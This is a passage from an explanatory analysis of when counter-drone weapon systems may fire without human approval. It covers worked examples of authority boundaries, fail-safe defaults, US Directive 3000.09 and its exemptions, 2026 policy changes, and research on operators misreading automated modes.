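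Drone B crosses the authority boundary by flying on. The system may act alone once less than six seconds remain, which at this speed happens at 300 + 40 × (15 + 6) = 1,140 metres. B covers the 360 metres to that point in nine seconds. An operator who doubts the label and picks up the phone may think that withholding approval prevents the shot, but it does so only for those nine seconds. The system then fires, and the interceptor hits B at about 540 metres.

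Designers can prevent this by adding a reject command that inhibits automatic fire on that one track. They could also bar the system from firing without approval on any drone for which it has already requested approval. Under that rule, an operator busy with other drones would let B through by not responding, which the automatic mode exists to prevent. The two designs may look the same on the screen for the first nine seconds.

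Whether the system fires at drone C depends on when the friendly aircraft leaves the sector. If it leaves after two seconds, C is at 920 metres with half a second left in which to launch, so the system fires immediately, and the launch looks sudden to the operator. If it leaves after three seconds, C is at 880 metres. An interceptor launched then would reach C only 280 metres from the site, so the weapon test fails and the system never fires.

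### How the boundary moves without operator action

In the example, every input except range stays constant. In practice, the others change too.

The speed in the formula is an estimate, and the software may revise it from 40 to 60 metres per second if the radar has only a short track of drone B. The time left then falls from 15 seconds to 5 (1,200 ÷ 60 − 15), and the system may fire at once with B still 1,500 metres away. In general, the system may act alone when a drone is closer than 300 + 21 × speed metres, which is 1,140 metres at 40 metres per second and 1,560 metres at 60. Because this boundary moves with the estimated speed, the operator cannot learn it as a fixed line on the map.

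A *confidence score* can change with the background behind the drone. Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (July 2026) reported on tests of the interceptor drone, whose software takes over the final attack. One operator said the software had more difficulty recognising a drone against trees than against blue sky. Suppose that drone A descends in front of a wood and its score drops from 0.95 to 0.88. The class test fails and the system requests approval with 2.5 seconds left, half of what the operator needs for one decision. The rule returns control to the operator too late, and in practice the drone gets through.

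If a score hovers around 0.90, the system's authority to fire may switch on and off several times a second. Engineers usually prevent this by using two thresholds. For example, the system might gain authority at 0.90 and lose it only below 0.85. It can then treat two drones with a score of 0.87 differently because one of them reached 0.90 a moment earlier.

Tracking software has a similar memory. In *Project SCOUT*, Yousuf, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an interceptor drone that blocks an intruder's path with its own body. Its software keeps a target through short gaps in detection and drops it after half a second without a valid detection. A drone at 40 metres per second travels 20 metres in that time. With a longer memory, the software would keep the target through more gaps, but the interceptor would steer by an old position for longer.

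*Losing a sensor* can remove permission to fire or add it. If the camera fails, the classifier has less evidence, the score may drop, and the system will request approval more often. But suppose the software applies the inhibit only when a receiver that listens for friendly aircraft reports one. If that receiver fails, it reports none, so the inhibit disappears and drone C becomes an automatic target like drone A, although nothing about the drones on the map has changed. The software can avoid this by allowing automatic fire only when the receiver is working and has found the sector clear.

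A weapon that loses its link keeps the last permission it received. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into autonomous machines, examines this problem for a search-and-rescue drone, not a weapon. In its example, the drone checks each manoeuvre against limits stored on board, whether or not it is connected. If headquarters withdraws the mission's authority during an outage, the order takes effect when the link returns. Until then, the drone may continue within the limits set in the mission plan.

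In an invented example, a plan lets the system keep its permission to fire for 60 seconds after the link fails. If a survey drone takes off five seconds into the outage, the base cannot withdraw that permission, and the system can still fire for another 55 seconds. A ten-second limit would cut that to five seconds, but the base would have no automatic defence against drones that crossed the boundary after the first ten seconds of the outage.

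*A setting from another post* can move the boundary at several bases at once. Suppose a headquarters that controls several bases expects a larger attack and raises the time limit from 6 seconds to 12. The boundary for drones at 40 metres per second moves out to 1,380 metres, and the system will fire on drone B after three seconds instead of nine. The local operator, who has changed nothing, will still expect nine unless the console announces the change. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that people tend to make different mistakes from one another, while identical systems can all fail in the same way, as they would here if headquarters sent every base the same badly chosen limit.

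Approvals can also expire. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) simulates drones guarding a coastal site, where the system may respond only if a threat is confirmed and the authorisation for that threat has not expired. The simulation can stage cases that are hard to arrange in live trials, such as a confirmed threat with authorisation withheld, evidence that comes just too late, or a sensor lost during an engagement. The study presents it as a step before field trials, which it cannot replace. An expiry time prevents the system from using an old approval after the situation has changed. But an operator who approved firing on drone B may find that the approval expired while the interceptor was still getting ready, or that it did not carry over when the radar lost B and started a new track.

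### Fail-safe and fail-active defaults

In most of these cases the system lacks information, so a test that should give yes or no gives "unknown". The designers must decide in advance how the system treats that result. With a *fail-safe* default, an unknown result removes permission to fire, while with a *fail-active* default the system keeps defending, usually with the last known value.

| What fails | Fail-safe default | Fail-active default |
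|---|---|---|
| Camera, during classification | The old score expires and the system requests approval | The system keeps the old score and may fire |
| Receiver for friendly aircraft | The system treats the sector as occupied and holds fire | The system treats the sector as clear |
| Link to the operator | Automatic permission ends | Permission continues until a preset limit |
| Interceptor's view of its target | The interceptor breaks off | The interceptor flies on to the predicted meeting point |

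"Safe" here means safe for whatever the weapon might hit by mistake. The SCOUT interceptor is an example of the fail-safe choice. It accepts movement commands only in one flight mode and with its controller switched on, and if the latest detection is too old, the software sets its commanded speed to zero. The interceptor then hovers, which makes it unlikely to hit anything but also means it no longer blocks.

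A simple comparison of harms can guide the choice. Let p be the probability that the unidentified object is hostile, H the harm if a hostile drone gets through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when:

p > F ÷ (F + H)

Suppose, with invented values, that the friendly aircraft might be a crewed helicopter, and that losing it would be 50 times as bad as letting one small drone reach the base. The system should then fire only if p exceeds 50 ÷ 51, or 98%. If the only friendly aircraft in the area are survey drones, each worth a tenth of the damage that an attack drone would do, the threshold falls to 9%. The formula ignores falling wreckage and the chance of a miss. It still suggests that a single default for the whole system is a poor choice, because the system should hold fire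 when the helicopter receiver has failed but may not need to when the survey-drone schedule is missing.

The formula also depends on p, which may be unknown when a sensor fails, and the designers cannot remove this weakness. If attacks are rare, most unidentified objects are harmless, and fail-safe is the better guess. During a large attack, the reverse may be true. A commander might therefore want to change the defaults along with the mode, and the operator would then have to know both the current mode and the defaults that apply.

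### What is public about real systems

Automatic defence under human supervision is old. CNAS (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that had human-supervised autonomous modes, for attacks too fast for a person to respond to. Public descriptions give much more detail about what these systems can do than about the conditions under which they do it.

The U.S. Navy states that Phalanx, one of its close-in weapons, automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Naval Sea Systems Command, which is responsible for the Navy's ship systems, says the Navy's close-in weapons exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a maker's brochure from General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems, describes Phalanx in nearly the same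 words as the Navy but adds "completely" before "autonomous". The brochure is weak confirmation of the Navy's description, since one text may derive from the other.

In its description of Phalanx, the Navy does not say whether the gun engages drones without approval. Its sentence about automatic engagement names missiles and fast aircraft. The Navy mentions unmanned aircraft separately, as targets that a camera added in the current version helps the gun to counter. The operator can break off an engagement with a manual override, which makes the automatic operation a form of supervised autonomy.

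**Patriot** crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, "to reduce the risk of fratricide", according to the US Army's air and missile defence manual, as quoted by Brookings. In that mode the system still detects and tracks targets, but a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, the operator can choose automatic or manual mode, and crews typically use automatic, according to the manual.

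The Patriot rule fits the comparison of harms, because an aircraft may carry a friendly crew and a ballistic missile never does. But the rule depends heavily on classifying the target correctly. In 2003 a Patriot battery identified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. Under the later rule, the same error would move an aircraft from the class that always needs a person's decision to the class that the system typically engages by itself.

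Raytheon, which makes Patriot, has described it as having "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". This description mixes supervised autonomy, in which a person can stop the system from firing, with a requirement that a person approve firing first. The manual's distinction between modes is much more informative.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists **Aegis**, the combat system on many US warships, with Phalanx and Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets themselves "under defined conditions". The report argues that such weapons should be certified before the military buys them. A US Department of Defense specification for ship manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, may indicate what form the conditions take. It requires combat-system manuals to cover a function through which people enter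 "doctrine", meaning rules that adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats and surroundings. These resemble the programmable rules in DARPA's system. The requirement applies to ship combat systems in general, so it doesn't show how Aegis's own modes differ.

Avicola's description of DARPA's test system is the closest public match to the seven-test rule, though it comes from the programme's manager. Once an interceptor's own sensor had found the target, it completed the engagement autonomously. A change in conditions after launch can protect a friendly aircraft only if the interceptor can still receive a command to break off. Avicola said the system had countered several drones in the demonstrations but could not say how many.

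**Bumblebee V2.** Public statements have credited this interceptor with more than it has been observed to do. When the Pentagon's counter-drone task force bought it in 2026, an Army officer said its software let it "identify, track and collide with other drones" (Unmanned Airspace, 2026). In April the task force's senior enlisted adviser, Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, said the drone could lock on to an adversary drone and engage it autonomously. But according to a photo caption in the article that quotes him, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS* (Scher, 2026), autonomous identification and interception were still under development.

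*Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense* (Scher, 2026) uses what was the official wording by July, that Bumblebee tracks and intercepts drones autonomously "with operator oversight". This leaves unclear whether the operator must approve the attack or can only stop it. According to Janes, whose reporter watched the same week's tests, the operator can let the drone hold its position while trying to lock on to the target. The software then handles most of the speed control in the final approach, with "some slight nudging" from the operator. The reporter saw the drone lock on to a target and lose it again, and miss several times before it succeeded. Rowley said that the technology was "definitely not there yet".

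The autonomy shown publicly at Fort Benning concerned the last part of the flight. Soldiers at the April event were still learning to decide when to launch. A drone that can chase a target by itself might one day be allowed to choose one, but that would require a separate permission, even though the word "autonomously" is used for both.

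## Who sets the conditions: policy, law and commanders' orders

The rule for the invented air base lets the system fire by itself only at a drone with a score of at least 0.90, and only when less than six seconds remain. A technician can type in those numbers, but people higher up decide which numbers the technician may choose and whether anyone at the base may switch the system to automatic.

### Six layers of permission

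| Layer | Who sets it | How it can narrow automatic fire | How it can widen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | States and legislatures | Forbids some attacks outright | Nobody in the chain of command can widen it |
| National policy | Defence ministry | Demands a review before forces receive a system | Grants exemptions and waivers |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders and the government | Require approval for every shot, or for some kinds of target | Permit automatic mode |
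| Weapon control order | Air defence commander | Limits fire to hostile drones, or stops it | Allows fire at unidentified drones |
| Site settings | Base commander and technicians | Smaller zone, higher score, shorter time limit | The reverse |
| Operator | Whoever is at the console | Switches to manual, vetoes a shot, enters an inhibit | Switches to automatic, if orders allow |

Each layer can set conditions only within the limits set by the layers above it. Suppose, with invented values, that the rules of engagement cap the time limit at 10 seconds, the base sets it to 6, and an operator who expects friendly traffic shortens it to 4. For drones flying at 40 metres per second, the system may then act without approval inside 1,060 metres, compared with 1,140 metres under the base's setting and 1,300 metres under the cap. A headquarters that wanted 12 seconds would first need new rules of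 engagement.

In armed conflict, the law of war requires commanders to attack only military targets, take precautions to protect civilians, and hold back when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Domestic law applies instead at bases at home in peacetime. In the United States, 10 U.S.C. § 130i lets the armed forces act against drones that threaten certain facilities and assets.

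Rules of engagement turn law and policy into instructions about when troops may use force. They usually depend on hostile acts and hostile intent. Sensors can't measure intent, so someone has to define it using things they can measure. A technician might define it as flying towards the base faster than 10 metres per second. A survey drone returning home at 14 metres per second would meet that definition, and the commander who approved the rules may never have seen the speed threshold.

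### Free, tight and hold

The three weapon control orders, weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold, set how sure air defence units must be of a target's identity before they fire. Weapons hold, the strictest, allows fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

None of the three orders settles whether a person must approve the shot. A unit can be under weapons free with every shot needing approval, or under weapons tight with the system firing by itself. The orders also often reach the crew by voice or text, and the system does not receive them unless someone enters them as a setting. If the invented system is in automatic mode and nobody changes anything, it behaves as follows:

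| Order | What the crew may do | What the system does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Fire at hostile and unknown drones | Fires at drones labelled hostile, requests approval for unknown ones |
| Weapons tight | Fire at hostile drones | Fires at drones labelled hostile, requests approval for unknown ones |
| Weapons hold | Fire in self-defence or on a formal order | Fires at drones labelled hostile, requests approval for unknown ones |

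The system's conditions for firing automatically stay the same whatever the weapons control order. They are stricter than a weapons free order requires, but under weapons hold the system may fire in violation of the order unless the operator switches it to manual.

Under weapons tight, the commander must also decide whether a software label counts as identification. If the scores are accurate, one in ten drones that score exactly 0.90 is not hostile, so a commander who accepts the label also accepts that error rate at the threshold. Requiring a person to check the video first is in effect requiring approval.

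Designers could build the order into the software, so that entering "hold" disables automatic fire. They would then have to decide whether the system may still fire in self-defence. A drone diving at the crew would justify a shot even under weapons hold, but the system can recognise such a drone only by its speed, heading and time to impact.

### Directive 3000.09

US policy on these weapons is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It replaced a 2012 version and sorts weapons by who selects the target.

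An *autonomous* weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* autonomous system is one that lets an operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A *semi-autonomous* system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and rank targets, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon onto the target.

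These definitions separate the four ways of giving permission described earlier. A system is semi-autonomous if the operator approves each target or a particular group of targets, such as the six drones now approaching from the south. The directive excludes a general class or type of target from the meaning of "specific target group", so permission to engage any drone of a certain model for the next hour makes the system autonomous. The veto design is operator-supervised. A system given permission in advance is operator-supervised only if someone can still stop an engagement in time, and the Pentagon gives no minimum number of seconds.

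The directive requires systems in every category to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, a commander may supply that judgment by setting the zone, hours and targets, even if nobody reviews the individual shot.

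Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that the military lacked the authority to take the human out of the loop, and that existing policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. A commander's permission the day before could meet that requirement. An operator who heard only the first half of the statement could reasonably conclude that the system always waits for approval.

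The directive sets one firm default. An engagement must stay within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and if the system cannot manage that, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. This fail-safe rule covers only engagements that overrun those limits. The Pentagon also states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so the policy largely leaves designers to decide what the system does by default when a camera or receiver fails.

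### The exemption that covers most drone defence

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and one under secretary take part in both reviews, and a different second under secretary joins them for each. Among other things, they check that the logic for selecting and engaging targets accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

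Some systems need no senior review, and one exemption might have been written with counter-drone systems in mind. Its wording sets several limits, which apply differently to an air base, a crewed armoured vehicle and a site in a city:

| Limit in the directive | Air base | Crewed vehicle | City site |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Operator-supervised" | Met if someone at the console can stop an engagement | Met if a crew member can do so while the vehicle is moving | As at the base |
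| "select and engage materiel targets" | Drones qualify | Drones qualify | Drones qualify, whoever is underneath |
| "for local defense" | The base and its approaches | The vehicle, probably also its convoy | One building, probably; a whole district is doubtful |
| "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" | Fast attack drones or a large group; not a hovering camera drone | As at the base | As at the base |
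| "installations with personnel" or "platforms with onboard personnel" | Met | Met | A staffed headquarters meets it, an unstaffed substation does not |

The base fits the exemption best. Its interceptors can be some kilometres away, because the exemption includes "networked defense" by a weapon outside the installation. The motion and time tests also help keep the base within the exemption, which covers only defense against urgent or massed attacks. If the base dropped both tests, the system could fire at any drone in the zone that was labelled hostile, including drones that were not part of such an attack.

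A vehicle loses the exemption if its crew searches for drones far from anything they are defending. A separate exemption covers the defence of remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. It also requires supervision and allows only materiel targets, but it is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks, so the Pentagon gives more freedom to a weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle than to one defending a crewed vehicle.

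The exemption restricts what the weapon aims at but does not mention bystanders, so the law and the rules of engagement have to protect people near the city site. A weapon aimed only at materiel can still kill people nearby. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that investigators believe a Russian drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians, selected propane tanks as its target. An interceptor over a city would normally carry far less explosive, but the drone it hits may be carrying a large amount.

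The rules for jammers are looser still. Autonomous systems that apply "non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets" are exempt from the senior review, with no requirement for supervision. Jamming may well be the mildest option over a city.

Exemption from the review is not approval to fire. The services must still test an exempt system, train its operators and obtain a legal review, and the Pentagon requires them to document why the exemption applies. Regional commanders need the senior officials' approval to use the weapon outside the exempt purposes or to modify it for such use. The interface rules also still apply, including the requirement that the display clearly show what the operator must do and what the system will do.

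It is unclear how often the senior review has taken place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. The publication inferred that either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers the review, or the Pentagon had waived it. The first explanation is plausible because supervised defences such as Phalanx are exempt. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon was by then declining to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

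### Changes in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of Defense, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. No new version appears to have been published by early November, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can check, although the Pentagon may have issued unpublished guidance.

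The memorandum gives some indication of what a new version might contain. Trump wants military AI to be controllable, which he defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary. Supervised autonomy can meet that definition without anyone approving each shot. He also wants to prevent companies from materially changing a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. That would bar a supplier from using an unannounced update to change when a counter-drone system may fire without approval, but the government could still approve such a change and fail to tell the operator.

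Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter of 12 June he warned that an update that weakened safeguards or reviews risked friendly fire and harm to civilians, and that the United States could lose access to bases abroad after such incidents. According to his office, he also asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from harming American troops. He gave no evidence in the letter that the drafters were ignoring these risks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions but need not rewrite them completely.

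Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to report information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to tell the defence committees about changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither law sets conditions for automatic fire. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's vote alone does not make them law.

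Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 aims to get counter-drone systems to units faster. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, officials who review requests must treat delay as an operational risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. It also reports that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and that a requester who gets no answer within 30 days must notify the secretary's front office. When testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

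The department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum does not change existing policies on operational use, including those for activities under § 130i. An operator's authority to fire therefore did not change between 27 and 29 September.

The memorandum may still affect the authority conditions indirectly. It bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Suppose one base has cleared a system to fire without approval when a drone is six seconds away, and a second base wants to use the same system for the same purpose with a limit of twelve seconds. Operators at the second base will have less time to approve a shot, and the system will fire automatically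 at more distant drones. Someone has to decide whether that is a material change. Local air traffic raises a similar question, because a class test that works well at a remote desert base may mislabel far more aircraft near a city.

With the exemption and the faster reviews combined, a supervised system defending a base skips the senior review, may get its legal review in 10 days, and can rely on another service's safety review. The people who write the rules of engagement and the site settings therefore have more of the responsibility for finding a badly chosen condition. The argument for accepting this is that a base without any defence is also in danger, and Hegseth's rule on delay requires officials to weigh that danger.

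Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it drops references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned-systems programmes, and that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. Vincent reports no change to the conditions for firing.

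### Other approaches and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts both real-time supervision and control through limits that people set on the system beforehand. The British policy is about as flexible as the American one, but more explicit that choosing the conditions can count as human control. Under it, the person who sets the zone and the time limit does part of the job that an approving operator would otherwise do.

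In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommended tighter limits. It said states should restrict where, for how long and against what autonomous weapons may operate, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present, and should ensure that people supervise them and can intervene in time. The invented air base might comply if its defended zone covered only military land, but a system on a city roof would not, even if it qualified for the American exemption. The ICRC's approach protects bystanders better, but it would require a headquarters in a city to approve each shot, which may not be enough against six drones at once.

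States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. According to Outlook India, they agreed in September 2026 on basic elements for a definition, and a review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November was to consider the next steps. The definition would not itself ban any weapon, but it would determine which weapons later rules cover. The ICRC classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. If states use a similar test, supervised counter-drone systems will fall within the definition, and any restriction would bind national policy and commanders' orders unless states make an exception for defence against drones and missiles.

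### One system, two categories

The Pentagon defines an autonomous system as one that *can* select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous system as one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A single counter-drone system can therefore fit both definitions. For senior review, a system with both modes counts as autonomous, even if a particular unit always runs it with approval required.

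Suppose two bases have bought the same system. At North Base, the rules of engagement require approval for every shot. At South Base, the commander permits automatic fire whenever an attack warning is in force. Both bases nominally own an autonomous weapon, but North Base uses its system as a semi-autonomous one. A soldier who transfers from South to North will find the same console, map and symbols, but different rules for firing.

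North Base can enforce its rule in several ways, and they matter most when the operator does nothing:

| How North Base requires approval | If a drone passes the other tests and the operator does nothing |
|---|---|
| It installs software without an automatic mode | The system waits |
| A supervisor locks the console in manual mode | The system waits until someone unlocks it |
| The operator chooses the mode and has chosen manual | The system waits |
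| The order is on paper and the console is in automatic mode | The system fires |

In the last case, the order binds the crew but has no effect on the machine. To comply, the operator has to stop every automatic engagement. An approval requirement normally prevents a shot if the operator does nothing, but here doing nothing allows it. The reverse mismatch can occur at South Base. If a commander declares an attack warning and permits automatic fire while the console is still in manual mode, the system keeps requesting approval from an operator who believes it is already defending the base.

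The directive puts a duty of care on the people who authorise or direct a weapon's use and on those who operate it. It does not specify how to divide the blame among them if an order and a console's setting differ. For example, an operator might come on shift at North Base, read "approval required" on the order board and sit down at a console that the previous crew left in automatic. When a drone labelled hostile appears with 2.5 seconds left, the new operator starts checking the video before deciding whether to approve, but the system fires before the check is finished.

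## How operators come to misread the conditions

The new operator at North Base trusted an order board that did not match the console. Operators can reach the same false belief just by watching the system work. People who use a machine form a mental model of how it behaves, which they use to predict what it will do next. Counter-drone operators build part of this model in training and much of the rest on shift, where the seven tests are mostly hidden from them.

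### From outcomes to a rule

The operator sees the system fire, request approval or hold fire, but not the software tests behind each outcome. A map that shows only type, speed and label does not show which test was decisive, so the operator looks for a visible feature that matches each outcome, most obviously range.

In the three-drone example, the system fired on A at 1,000 metres and requested approval for B at 1,500 metres. It held fire on C, which was as close as A, because a friendly aircraft was in C's sector. Suppose an operator's first 20 engagements have all been like B. The operator answers each request within five seconds, and an interceptor stops the drone. The simplest rule that fits all 20 cases is that the system always requests approval.

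Operators who answer promptly are less likely to notice the mistake. If nobody had answered, the system would have fired on B by itself after nine seconds, but an operator who always answers within five seconds never sees that happen. When a drone like A then appears late from behind a hill, the system fires while the operator is still waiting for the request.

Another operator has always worked beside a colleague who dealt with the distant drones, and has seen the system fire on everything inside 1,100 metres. The operator has concluded that the system handles the close ones. On a first shift alone, the operator sees C at 1,500 metres, expects the system to fire when C gets closer, and turns to other work. But the friendly aircraft is already in the sector, so the system will hold fire. The operator has fifteen seconds to ask the friendly pilot to turn away, or to check whether the inhibit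 is left over from an earlier flight, but does neither. When C reaches 1,000 metres, 2.5 seconds are left, and pressing the approve button has no effect.

| Inferred rule | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It always asks me" | Wrong: the system fires | Right for nine seconds | Wrong: no request comes |
| "It handles the close ones" | Right | Right, including the automatic shot at 1,140 m | Wrong: the system holds fire |

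Neither operator has been careless, since each rule fits everything its operator has seen. Wrong rules can last a long time because the exceptions are rare. If 5% of engagements at a base are automatic, an operator who has handled 20 has a 36% chance of never having seen one (0.95²⁰). After 50 engagements, the chance is still about 8%.

Research on autopilots supports the idea that such errors come from the machine's logic. One method uses the complexity of an autopilot's mode logic to predict which parts of it pilots will misunderstand, and its developer reports that the predictions agreed well with errors seen in operation.

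### Evidence from drone operators and from pilots

Researchers have tested very little of this on counter-drone operators. The most direct account comes from Doroftei and colleagues, who observed interfaces from several makers in trials. They warn that classifiers whose logic operators cannot follow may produce automation surprises, and they note that interface design has received less systematic attention than sensors. Their paper is good evidence that people who work with these systems are concerned about the problem, but to protect the trial participants, they describe only general patterns and do not report how many operators misread a system or how often.

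Most of the numbers and both main terms come from airline cockpits. Mode confusion is an operator's false belief about which mode is active or what it does. An automation surprise is an automatic action, or a failure to act, that the operator did not expect and cannot explain. An operator with mode confusion may have no surprises on a quiet shift. Drone C may still surprise an operator who knows that the console is in automatic, because the mode is only one of seven tests.

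In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University studied both problems in the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can fly a programmed route and sometimes changes mode without a command from the pilots. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds of those agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had experienced these problems were probably more likely to answer, so the shares among all pilots may have been lower.

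The researchers then put 20 pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco that contained situations designed to expose gaps in their understanding. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training. Fewer than a third had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, and the difficulties came mainly in unusual situations.

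Twenty pilots is a small sample, and cockpits and training have changed since then. Pilots also supervise a machine that steers an aircraft, with a colleague in the next seat, while a counter-drone operator supervises a machine that can fire, and the operator may have only seconds to act. But in both jobs, the machine changes its behaviour according to rules that the person cannot fully see.

### Expecting a request

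An operator who believes that approval is required assumes the system will not fire until they answer. They may zoom in with the camera or phone the control tower, but in automatic mode the system can fire while they do so. They might also assume that opening a track's video, or taking manual control of the camera, pauses automatic fire on that track. Some consoles might work this way, but none of the seven tests provides for such a pause.

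Sixteen of the 20 pilots made a comparable mistake when the experimenters asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. The autothrottle sets engine power automatically, and below 64 knots it drives the throttles towards take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they advance again. The sixteen said they would pull back the throttles, reverse the thrust and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the experimenters asked directly about disconnecting it, three pilots realised their omission, and two were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case.

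The pilots were told in the question that the autothrottle was on, so their mistake was about what it would do. Many assumed that taking hold of the controls would give them control. They answered before take-off and did not have to act on their answers, so some might have caught the error in a real aborted take-off. An operator facing drone A has 2.5 seconds to notice the same kind of error.

### Waiting for a shot that will not come

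An operator who has always seen a condition met has no reason to think of it as a condition. Someone who has never had a friendly aircraft in the sector does not notice the friendly-aircraft inhibit, and someone who has only worked with the console in automatic does not notice the mode setting.

In the simulator, the automatic approach mode would not start the descent until pilots lowered a target altitude on one panel. Eight of the 20 pilots, five of them experienced on the aircraft, switched on the mode without lowering the target and were surprised when the aircraft stayed level. Seven pilots, five of them trainees, entered new targets at least once but forgot to activate a mode that would use them. The researchers suspected the layout, because in most of these cases the pilots typed the values in one place and had to press a button elsewhere. South Base has the same weakness if its commander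 declares automatic fire over the radio and someone else has to change the console.

One incident from the questionnaire shows what the wait can lead to. A crew had levelled off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000 and had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then flew past the point where its descent should have begun. While the pilots worked out why, their speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. With Drone C, the system could similarly do nothing for too long and then, if the friendly aircraft leaves in time, fire abruptly.

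Vague labels make this error more likely. "Auto" on a counter-drone console might mean automatic tracking, automatic identification, a camera that follows the target by itself, or permission to fire. Doroftei et al. describe interfaces with short prompts such as "auto-tracking armed", which at least name the function. If that prompt were shortened to "AUTO ARMED" to fit a small screen, an operator could think the system will shoot.

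A system's name can change what users expect of it, as it has with cars. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the gap between what Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" suggest and the driver assistance the cars provided. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote after a test drive that he had missed his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. The first fatal US crash involving Autopilot happened weeks later. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. US regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role.

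These cases do not isolate the effect of the name, because the drivers had also seen the system work well for many miles. They were not required to have training, whereas operators of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons are. The comparison is closest for an operator who gets a new function through an update. In December 2023, Kahn and colleagues report, Tesla sent two million cars new software meant to keep drivers more attentive, with a written summary that owners could skip. It was not clear whether the changes worked, and in April 2024 US regulators opened an investigation that covered the update.

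### The right outcome for the wrong reason

Sometimes the system does what the operator expected, but for a reason the operator has not understood. These cases do the most to preserve a mistaken idea of how the system works, because nothing surprises the operator.

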